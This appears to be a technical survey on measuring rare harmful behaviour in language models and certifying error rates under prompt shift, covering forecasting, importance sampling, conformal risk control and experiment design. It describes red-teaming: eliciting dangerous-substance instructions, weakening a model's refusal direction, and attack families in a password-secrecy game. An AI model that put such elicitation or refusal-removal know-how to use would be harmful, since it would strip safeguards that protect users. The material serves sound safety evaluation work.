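Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend had continued, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Extrapolation looks more promising when each test gives more information than a pass or a fail.

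### Forecasting the worst prompt

If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 replies, a test with one reply per prompt will probably record a pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the prompt leads to a bad reply. Prompts that never failed in the test can still differ in p by many orders of magnitude, and the highest values indicate how high p might be in a larger set of prompts.

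The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw m test prompts at random and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to estimate the highest score among n prompts.

If the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is at least 10⁻⁸ for one prompt in 100 and at least 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent halves at each step, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A model that looked safe on 1,000 prompts would then have about a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to the worst of 100,000.

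The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a straight line on this kind of plot (the Gumbel case). Others have tails that bend, and ten points from a small sample can't reliably show which kind of tail a model has.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

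Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test prompts, 72% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know by sampling complete replies and searching them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

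Unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, the forecast has no confidence level. It depends on the assumption that the line continues beyond the sample. For the worst case, Jones and colleagues could check that assumption only up to 90,000 prompts, which is few enough to test directly, but the forecast is meant for millions or billions. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ.

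### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast needs p for each prompt, and estimating it by sampling replies until a bad one turns up can take a long time. Angell and colleagues asked five open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 random replies per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. Part of that increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would flag 63% of the questions at least once.

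Their remedy is importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the direction in its activations that is associated with refusing. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the original gives harmful replies with a probability of 0.0001 and the unsafe version with a probability of 0.2, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every harmful reply. A thousand samples from the unsafe version then contain about 200 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate of the original's rate of harmful replies is therefore 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.0001, whereas a thousand samples from the original would probably have contained no harmful replies.

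Importance sampling gives estimates that average out to the true value over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the particular harmful replies that the original tends to give. Unlike Nazeri and colleagues' search, importance sampling does not give a proven lower bound for a prompt.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Their comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per question, too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

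They also had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of that question's 25 rewordings.

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries whose risk is at most τ, then the probability that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

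1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The 7,725 rewordings were divided at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But the split ignored which question each rewording came from. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given question land on the same side is about 1 in 7,500, so very probably each of the 309 questions appears on both sides. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar questions. Testing predictions about new questions would require putting all the rewordings of each question on the same side.

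The formula also can't account for risks higher than any in the evaluation set. If no evaluation query has a risk above τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted probability is zero, however large n is. Jones and colleagues fit a line to get past this limit.

### When the forecast is too low

In Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast has three main parts:

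forecast − actual worst score ≈ sampling noise + curvature − missing kinds

With ten fitted points, the noise tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature can make it too high or too low, depending on how the tail bends. The last term appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. If common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no other forecasting method could do better from the same sample.

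Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors using real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word and made forecasts from 44 prompts at a time. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true worst probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Jones and colleagues had used larger samples. Their prompts were also probably more alike, because one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from a single instruction.

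Forecasts were less accurate when the deployment prompts deliberately differed from the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. They took the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from four other families. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.8 when both sets came from the same mixture. All 70 cases used the same model with different passwords, and even the unshifted version included rare attacks that a small test would usually miss, so these figures don't show how often forecasts fail elsewhere.

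Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, make the forecast, and adjust the weights to reduce the forecast's error. A model could also become predictable by getting worse, as happened in an early version, where the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so they block any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk score.

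In the password game, this reduced the typical forecast error from 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3, much more than ordinary safety training did. But in a grid game with rare traps, training the agent only to play better improved the forecasts just as much.

The first attempts on real user messages broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those results as evidence for the method. A gentler version left the replies intact and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of messages, though by less.

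Training also helped in the shifted password game, where it reduced the typical error from 3.7 orders of magnitude to 0.7. But Schwarzer and Niekum had to train with the same split between mild and severe attacks, which requires samples of the prompts that will arrive after release. They didn't test a shift that was missing from the training, or users who adapt their prompts to the model.

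## What happens to a guarantee when the prompts change?

Suppose a tester has shown that a model fails on at most 1% of prompts from a distribution P, and users then send prompts from another distribution, Q. To use this result to bound the failure rate on Q, the tester needs a limit on how much Q differs from P. There are several ways to express such a limit, and each leads to a theorem that gives a bound. With text, the hard part is finding out whether the limit holds.

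### Total variation and density ratio

Assume for now that the right answer to each prompt stays the same, so the only change is covariate shift. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no prompts in common. The prompts on which the model fails are one such set, so

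failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + total variation distance

With a distance of 0.10, the 1% failure rate can rise to at most 11%. It reaches 11% if a tenth of the traffic moves from prompts the model handles well to prompts on which it fails.

The density ratio of a prompt is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If no prompt is more than B times as common as before, the failing prompts together can't be more than B times as common either:

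failure rate under Q ≤ B × failure rate under P

With B = 5, the 1% becomes at most 5%.

Which bound is better depends on how the prompts change. A density ratio of at most 5 is compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.8, for which the first bound is 81%. But if 1% of the new traffic consists of prompts that never occurred before, their density ratio is infinite and the second bound gives no guarantee. If the ratio is at most 5 for the other 99%, combining the two arguments gives a bound of 5% + 1% = 6%.

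Both bounds are exact for the model with 65,536 inputs, whose 16 bad inputs went from 0.024% to 50% of requests. The total variation distance is about 0.4998, and adding it to the old failure rate gives 50%. The density ratio of each bad input is 2,048, and multiplying the old failure rate by it also gives 50%.

### Prompts that move a short distance

Total variation treats a slightly reworded prompt as completely new. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by using a measure of distance between two prompts, such as the distance between their embeddings. It is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing the old traffic with the new.

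If the probability of failure changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two prompts in a pair differ in that probability by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + L × Wasserstein distance

With L = 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, the 1% becomes at most 6%.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) proposes computing L by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network and the loss function. This fails for most language models, because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The derivation also doesn't account for similar prompts that have different right answers. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the formula implies that no covariate shift can make it less accurate. But if users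 stop asking whether 7 is prime and start asking whether 8 is, its failure rate goes from 0 to 100%.

L therefore has to limit changes in the failure probability itself. Adding the word "not" to a text prompt can raise that probability from 0 to 1.

The distance is also hard to estimate. In one dimension, Gokavarapu and colleagues compute it exactly for two samples by sorting them. In d dimensions, the error of an estimate from n prompts can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). In 100 dimensions, halving the error could then take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many prompts, and embeddings usually have more than 100 dimensions.

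### Allowing the right answers to change

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that also covers changes in the right answers. It refers to a class H of models that includes the model under test:

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + D + β

D is the largest difference between P and Q in how often two models from H disagree. β, the joint error, is the lowest sum of old and new failure rates that any single model in H achieves. Suppose D is 4% and the model with the lowest sum fails on 1% of the old prompts and 2% of the new ones, so β is 3%. For a model that fails on 1% of the old prompts, the bound on its failure rate on the new prompts is 1% + 4% + 3% = 8%.

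The proof compares the model under test with that best model:

1. On new prompts, the tested model can fail only where it disagrees with the best model or where the best model fails too.
2. The two models disagree on new prompts at most D more often than on old ones.
3. On old prompts, they disagree only where at least one of them fails.

Adding these up gives the bound. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) presents the same argument as a chain of triangle inequalities.

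The joint error β includes a failure rate on new prompts, the kind of quantity the tester was trying to avoid measuring. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying β usually requires at least some prompts from the new distribution with known right answers. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the bound to identifying what the opinions in a review are about, notes only that β should be small.

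Estimating D doesn't require labels, since it depends only on disagreements between models. But *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) warns that both D and total variation may be hard to estimate in practice, because each is a maximum over a very large set. The problem is worse for a class as flexible as "all language models of this size", which probably contains two models that agree on every sampled old prompt and disagree on every sampled new one. The estimate of D would then be close to 1 even if the distribution hadn't changed.

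### Measuring how far apart two sets of prompts are

Counting how often each prompt occurs in two samples doesn't work for text, because long prompts hardly ever repeat. If there are 10¹² equally likely prompts, two samples of 10,000 will almost certainly have no prompt in common. The measured total variation distance is then 1, although both samples came from the same distribution.

A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If it is right 55% of the time on held-out prompts, half old and half new, the total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. But the transfer bound requires an upper limit on the distance, and the classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit. A classifier that does no better than guessing may have missed a rare phrase that makes the model fail.

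Sorting the prompts into topics and comparing the topic shares can also underestimate the distance, because two distributions over topics are never further apart than the distributions over the prompts themselves.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) bounds the extra risk from drifting prompts by an unknown constant times a measurable quantity, which is based on how far the current prompt's embedding is from those of past prompts. Opoku and Banahene state that the bound describes how the extra risk scales and is not a "computable certificate".

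Density ratios are also hard to estimate for prompts that were rare in the old traffic. Suppose 1% of the new prompts ask about student loans, and a random sample of 10,000 old prompts contains none. With 95% confidence, student loans made up at most 0.03% of the old traffic, so the ratio is at least 33. The sample gives no upper limit on the ratio, which is infinite if nobody asked about student loans before. The old test also contains no information about how the model handles questions about student loans.

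### Two worlds with the same data

Even a perfect measurement of the prompts cannot detect conditional shift. Suppose the bank's assistant has a failure rate of 1% in March. A fifth of the questions are about the overdraft fee, and it answers all of those correctly. In April, the tester collects 10,000 new questions, but not their correct answers, and the mix of questions is exactly the same as in March.

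If the overdraft fee hasn't changed, the failure rate is still 1%. But if the bank raised the fee on 1 April, the assistant is still quoting the old one, and its failure rate is now 21%.

The tester has the model's weights, the March results, the April questions, and the assistant's replies to those questions with its confidence in each reply. All of this is the same in both worlds, so any method that computes a bound from it must give the same result in both. A bound of 5% would be false in the second world, where a valid bound must be at least 21%, but a bound that high is useless in the first.

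The total variation distance between the March and April questions is 0 in both worlds, and every density ratio is 1. Gokavarapu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the inputs shift only slightly but every right answer changes, and the failure rate rises from 0 to 1.

The tester can tell the two worlds apart by labeling a few April questions. In the second world, the chance that 20 random April questions contain no failure is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%. The bank could also tell the tester that it has changed the fee.

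### Conformal risk control

Many systems can decline to answer, or pass a request to a person, when the model is unsure. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing how much uncertainty to allow. It requires an uncertainty score for each prompt and a calibration set of n labelled prompts. The system answers a prompt if its score is at most a threshold τ, so raising τ never reduces the number of wrong answers.

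Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use the standard rule for AI agents that call software tools. For a question-answering system, the rule is to pick the largest τ for which

(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen limit. With 99 calibration prompts and a limit of 10%, the threshold can allow at most nine wrong answers. The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next prompt is then at most 10%.

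This guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the next prompt were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is the share of wrong answers among all of them. Its result is still unknown, so the rule counts it as wrong by adding 1 to the number of wrong answers.

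Because of that extra 1, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples. Rahman and colleagues wanted to apply this limit separately to each type of value in a tool call. They had at most 22 examples of credentials, such as passwords, so they had to pool them with other high-risk types.

The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that a single calibration set can produce a threshold with a risk above 10% without contradicting the theorem.

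When the prompts change, exchangeability no longer holds, but the risk can still be bounded using the total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions. If the original risk limit is 10% and the distance is 0.10, the risk could be as high as 20%. Since the distance is rarely known, Rahman and colleagues don't call a threshold certified after a shift unless they have recalibrated it on new data.

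### Repair by reweighting

If the right answers haven't changed and the density ratios are known, the old calibration set can be reused. Each prompt counts in proportion to its density ratio, so a prompt that is now twice as common counts twice.

Suppose the bank calibrates on 80 questions from existing customers and 20 from students, with four wrong answers in each group. That is 8% overall. If students now send half of all questions, each student question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated risk becomes

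(4 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.625) / 100 = 12.5%

so the bank has to lower the threshold to get back under 10%.

The weights also make the calibration set less informative. Here its effective size falls from 100 to 64, because the 20 student questions now have to represent as much traffic as the 80 customer questions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require larger calibration samples, and that capping the weights generally biases the estimate.

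Knowing only an upper limit on the ratios is much less useful than knowing the ratios. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer a minimum share of the new traffic and keep the share of wrong answers below a limit. They prove that if only the upper limit on the ratios is known, no method can reliably certify both requirements over all such shifts, however large the samples. Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with the exact weights but only 8 with estimated ones, and none of these certificates was false. When the questions changed from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the method certified nothing.

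In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) avoid weights by setting a separate threshold for each group of questions. They tested this on Qwen3-4B with school science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence to limit wrong answers to 10% of the answers given.

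They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. With a single threshold, the risk averaged 9.9% and exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded 10%. The levels were based on the model's own uncertainty, which exaggerates the effect. When another model's scores defined difficulty, the risk exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with a single threshold and in 2% with separate thresholds.

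Even without a shift, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, although at 95% confidence this should happen in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. Two more likely causes are chance variation in the test questions and choosing among 100 thresholds using the same calibration data.

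### A new template for the same questions

Salem and colleagues also kept the science questions and changed the text around them. They calibrated the threshold with a default template, then switched to two others, one with an instruction to reason step by step and one in formal academic language.

| Template | Threshold | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
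| Default | Original | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | Original | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | Original | 20.3% | 67.4% |
| Reasoning | Recalibrated | 6.7% | 36.0% |

With the reasoning template, the risk was twice the limit. Recalibration brought it back down, but out of 1,000 questions, the recalibrated system gives about 201 fewer right answers along with about 113 fewer wrong ones. Recalibration made no difference for the formal template.

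The transfer bounds are the same for both templates. Every prompt in a new template is a new string of text, so the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratios are infinite. If we treat only the question as the input, the distance is 0 and every question gets a weight of 1. The model's confidence changed in how well it indicated whether the model was right, and the tester can only see that with labelled answers.

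Salem and colleagues attribute the rise in errors to the reasoning template making the model less certain, even when it is right. That would explain why the system answered fewer questions, but greater uncertainty alone should make a fixed threshold stricter. The higher error rate means answers with low uncertainty scores were wrong more often. The result covers one model and one template of each kind, so it doesn't show that reasoning prompts generally have this effect.

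### Two kinds of shift on CLINC

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares label shift with conditional shift on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. The assistant has to recognize what the user wants or notice that the request is out of scope. The target was for at least 90% of the answers given to be right.

The label-shift test raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%. With the old threshold, only 75.3% of the answers were right. The conditional-shift test kept the same requests but turned some of the confident, correct answers into errors.

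| Shift | Repair | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident right answers become wrong | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident right answers become wrong | Fresh labels | No certificate | 0% |

With exact weights, the system met the target again without new labels, but calculating those weights required knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests. Priye and colleagues also estimated the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old requests from new ones. With the estimated weights, the system answered more requests but missed the target, which suggests that the classifier underestimated the increase in the share of out-of-scope requests.

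Weighting can't correct for the conditional shift because the requests are the same as before, so every weight is 1. Fresh labels worked at 5%, though coverage fell by about half. At 10%, about a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, so probably no group of answers can be certified as 90% right.

The shift also has to be detected, and a monitor can miss a small one. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. A shift of that size adds just two or three errors to every 100 confident answers, which is hard to tell from chance.

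### Which shifts can be repaired

Old labels are enough to repair the guarantee if the old sample contains the kinds of prompts that are now common, the model is still right on them as often as before, and the new proportions are known. The extra hard questions on ARC and the out-of-scope requests on CLINC met the first two conditions. The raised overdraft fee and the reasoning template don't meet the second, and the student loan prompts don't meet the first. In those three cases, the tester needs labels from the new traffic.

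Setting a new threshold may not take many labelled prompts. Salem and colleagues took a threshold set for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, and applied it to the ARC questions. It was too strict, so the model could answer only 28.8% of them. Using estimated weights raised this to 37.8%. With 100 labelled ARC questions and no old data, the model could answer 55.9%, and with 500 it could answer 70.4%. With 25 it could answer none, because guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct.

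Fresh labels restore the guarantee by making the system refuse more, and they leave the model's answers as they were. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least it has to refuse. If a share m of all answers would be wrong and the limit is α, the system must refuse at least

(m − α) / (1 − α)

of the prompts. Suppose 270 of 900 answers would be wrong and the limit is 10%. Even a system that refuses only wrong answers has to refuse 200 of them, which leaves 70 wrong answers among 700. A real uncertainty score also rejects right answers, so the actual cost is higher. Getting more right answers under the limit requires a better model or a better score.

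Some systems adjust the threshold continuously. In the method that Opoku and Banahene analyse, each violation makes the next threshold more cautious and each success makes it slightly less cautious. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the average violation rate over 10,000 prompts is within 0.91 percentage points of the target, whatever the prompts are. Because this guarantee covers only the average, it permits 900 prompts without a violation followed by 100 violations in a row. The method also requires the true result after every prompt, which is seldom available to a deployed chatbot.

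Kotte found that a similar method reduced violations from 60% to 4% under gradual change. Kotte also moved thresholds abruptly from one dataset to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit, the risk exceeded the limit in 14, with every step size tried. A separate monitor that received the right answer for every prompt certified none of the 16.

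## How should a prompt-shift experiment be designed, and what does a stable result show?

To bound the effect of a shift, testers need a limit on how far the prompts can change, and with text they rarely have one. A more direct approach is a prompt-shift experiment, in which they measure something on one set of prompts and again on a deliberately different set. Andric ran a small one for BlockCert, the method that certifies surrogates of a model's blocks from recorded activations. After certifying five TinyLlama blocks on the four default prompts (90 tokens), Andric measured the same errors on the ten stress prompts (251 tokens). The paper gives before-and-after figures for three of the blocks:

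| Block | Mean error, default prompts | Mean error, stress prompts | Coverage, default prompts | Coverage, stress prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00169 | 0.00176 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.00657 | 0.00607 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 0.0266 | 0.0238 | 0.945 | 0.955 |

Coverage is the share of tokens on which the surrogate comes close enough to the original. The largest change in coverage here was one percentage point, which is two or three of the 251 tokens. All five blocks stayed above the certification threshold, and blocks 5 and 15 had slightly smaller errors on the stress prompts than on the prompts used to certify them.

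This result provides little evidence about whether a certificate carries over to new prompts. The surrogates are copies whose only errors come from rounding, and rounding depends very little on whether the text is a contract or a poem, so anyone who knew how Andric built them could have predicted the result.

The design would also have made a real problem hard to find. The ten hand-written stress prompts covered eight kinds of text. If a surrogate went wrong on 30% of prompts with code, a single code prompt would miss the problem 70% of the time. No prompt had more than 36 tokens, so the experiment barely tested length. It also included no surrogate that should have failed, so we can't tell whether it would have caught a bad one.

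### Start with a claim that has a number in it

Suppose a team replaces part of a model with a simpler surrogate and wants to claim that the resulting model works on new prompts. "Robust to rewording" is too vague to test, so the team could instead claim that rewording a question changes the model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. This 2-point limit is called the margin.

The margin should be the largest change that wouldn't matter in use. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows 10 percentage points to match the width of its difficulty bands, though that would be a lot for a medical assistant.

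The next step is to choose the shifts:

| Shift | How to produce it | Can each new prompt have an old partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the question or add typos | Yes |
| Template | Keep the question and change the instructions around it | Yes |
| Language | Translate the prompt | Yes, if the translation is faithful |
| Length | Put irrelevant text before the question | Yes |
| Several turns | Spread the question over several messages | Yes |
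| Topic | Take questions from another field | No |
| Hostile prompts | Let an attacker rewrite requests until one works | Yes, the original request |

An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling prompts, so the share of hostile prompts that succeed depends on the attacker's skill and patience and isn't a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

Prompts also come in families that share an origin, such as a template, topic or author. If the team adjusts its surrogate using some prompts from a template, other prompts from that template are a weak test. The team should set aside whole families from the start. Angell and colleagues didn't do this, because they split their reworded questions at random.

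The team should then fix the margin, the prompts and the scoring method before it sees any results. Teams rarely do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

Leaving the choice of prompts open is just as risky. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for searching and sorting, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Any of the six, including the one that normally came last, ranked first when it was given its best prompts and the others their worst. This requires control over every model's prompts, but choosing the best prompts for only one model while the others kept their defaults could still lift it from fifth place to third.

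### Measure the noise before the shift

Two measured failure rates usually differ even if the prompt distribution hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts and a tester draws two separate samples of 100 from the same distribution. About one time in twenty, the observed failure rates will differ by more than 8 percentage points. The variation that occurs without a shift is the noise floor, which the tester can estimate by splitting the old prompts in half at random and comparing the failure rates of the halves.

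Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show that the best-scoring prompt can change when only the test problems change. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and compared the same prompts on five random samples of 50 problems. Two samples agreed on the best prompt 30% of the time for Mistral-7B and 10% of the time for the other two models. With 200 problems per sample, agreement was still only 20–30%. These percentages are rough, because five samples give just ten pairs to compare. A developer who saw a different winner after some real shift could easily blame the shift for a change caused by the choice of problems.

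Randomness in the model's replies can add noise too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran language-model judges five times with identical prompts. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.89 with almost no randomness in token choice and 0.39 at a common higher setting. Rewording the judges' instructions at the low setting gave an average of 0.40 in the detailed results, although the text also gives 0.24. By the 0.40 figure, rerunning the same prompt at the higher setting caused about as much disagreement as rewording it did at the low one.

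Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built the noise floor into their design. Each of 25 judges received every item four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. The cost of rewording is

agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings agreed for 99.8% of summaries when the instructions stayed the same and for 79.2% when they were reworded, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

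This subtraction can mislead when the repeats disagree a lot. One DeepSeek judge gave the same rating to 63.0% of summaries when the instructions were identical and 62.8% when they were reworded. It changed more than a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same, so the 0.2-point difference doesn't show that its ratings are stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when agreement between repeats is below 90%. They set that limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting made the repeats so noisy that the whole effect disappeared.

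### Include something that should fail

A positive control is a known bad case included to check that the experiment detects it. For Andric's experiment, one could use a copy of a block whose attention can't reach back more than 24 positions. The default prompts have at most 24 tokens, so this copy would pass on all of them and go wrong only on longer prompts. If the stress prompts didn't expose it, good results for the other copies would mean very little.

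A prompt-shift experiment needs controls because a measurement can be stable without responding to what it is meant to measure. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that estimates whether an answer is right using only the difficulty of the question. The method scored a perfect 1.00 for giving equal confidence to answers with the same meaning, and 0.00 for telling apart answers with different meanings. Most of the ten real methods they tested were also stable but bad at telling different answers apart.

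The first version of JudgeSense had a similar fault. Its comparisons always listed the better candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfectly stable and accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and the new one shows each pair in both orders.

A control can also test whether the margin is small enough to detect a real difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they send tokens to specialized parts of the network. With a margin of 0.03 in the loss, all ten pairs of models counted as equivalent, but a control model that was better did not. With a margin of 0.02, only five of the ten pairs counted as equivalent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin, so it matters who chose 0.03 and when.

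### Change one thing at a time, then combine

Andric changed topic, language and style together. If the errors had risen, nobody could have told which change was responsible. A better plan is to test the original prompts, then test them with only the template changed, with only the language changed, and with both changed.

The combined test is necessary because the joint effect of several changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of small changes to questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested Qwen3-8B on the altered versions. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change. The order of the changes also mattered, so adding typos before splitting words can have a different effect from adding them afterwards.

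Wherever possible, each new prompt should be a changed version of an old one. If a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in the other, the question's difficulty can't be the reason. With separate sets of questions, one set may just be harder. Pairing prompts this way also reduces the number of questions needed, often by a large factor.

### How many prompts?

Suppose a shift raises the failure rate to 10%. An experiment the size of Andric's, with ten new prompts, would produce no failures with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With fifty prompts, that probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. It takes 29 prompts to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

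But one failure doesn't show that the shift raised the failure rate. If the model failed on 2% of the old prompts, the tester needs about 106 prompts in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

These numbers also apply to each family separately. Fifty prompts spread evenly over ten templates give only five per template. If only one template raises the failure rate to 10%, its five prompts will still all pass 59% of the time.

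### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a model fails on 5 of 50 old prompts and 9 of 50 new ones. The failure rate rises from 10% to 18%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point fall to a 22-point rise. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a 20-point rise, so this result doesn't show that the model is stable. With fewer prompts, even a larger change could fail to reach significance.

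An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin and rejects this only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a fall of that size and one against a rise, each with a 5% risk of error. The tester can run both by computing a 90% confidence interval for the change, which leaves 5% at each end, and checking whether the whole interval lies within the margin.

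Take 1,000 questions, each in two wordings. Suppose 60 go from right to wrong under the new wording and 50 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, and the standard error is

√((0.11 − 0.01²) / 1,000) ≈ 1.05 percentage points

where 0.11 is the share of questions whose result changed. The 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.05, so it runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.7. With a margin of 2 points, the test fails, although the difference isn't significant either.

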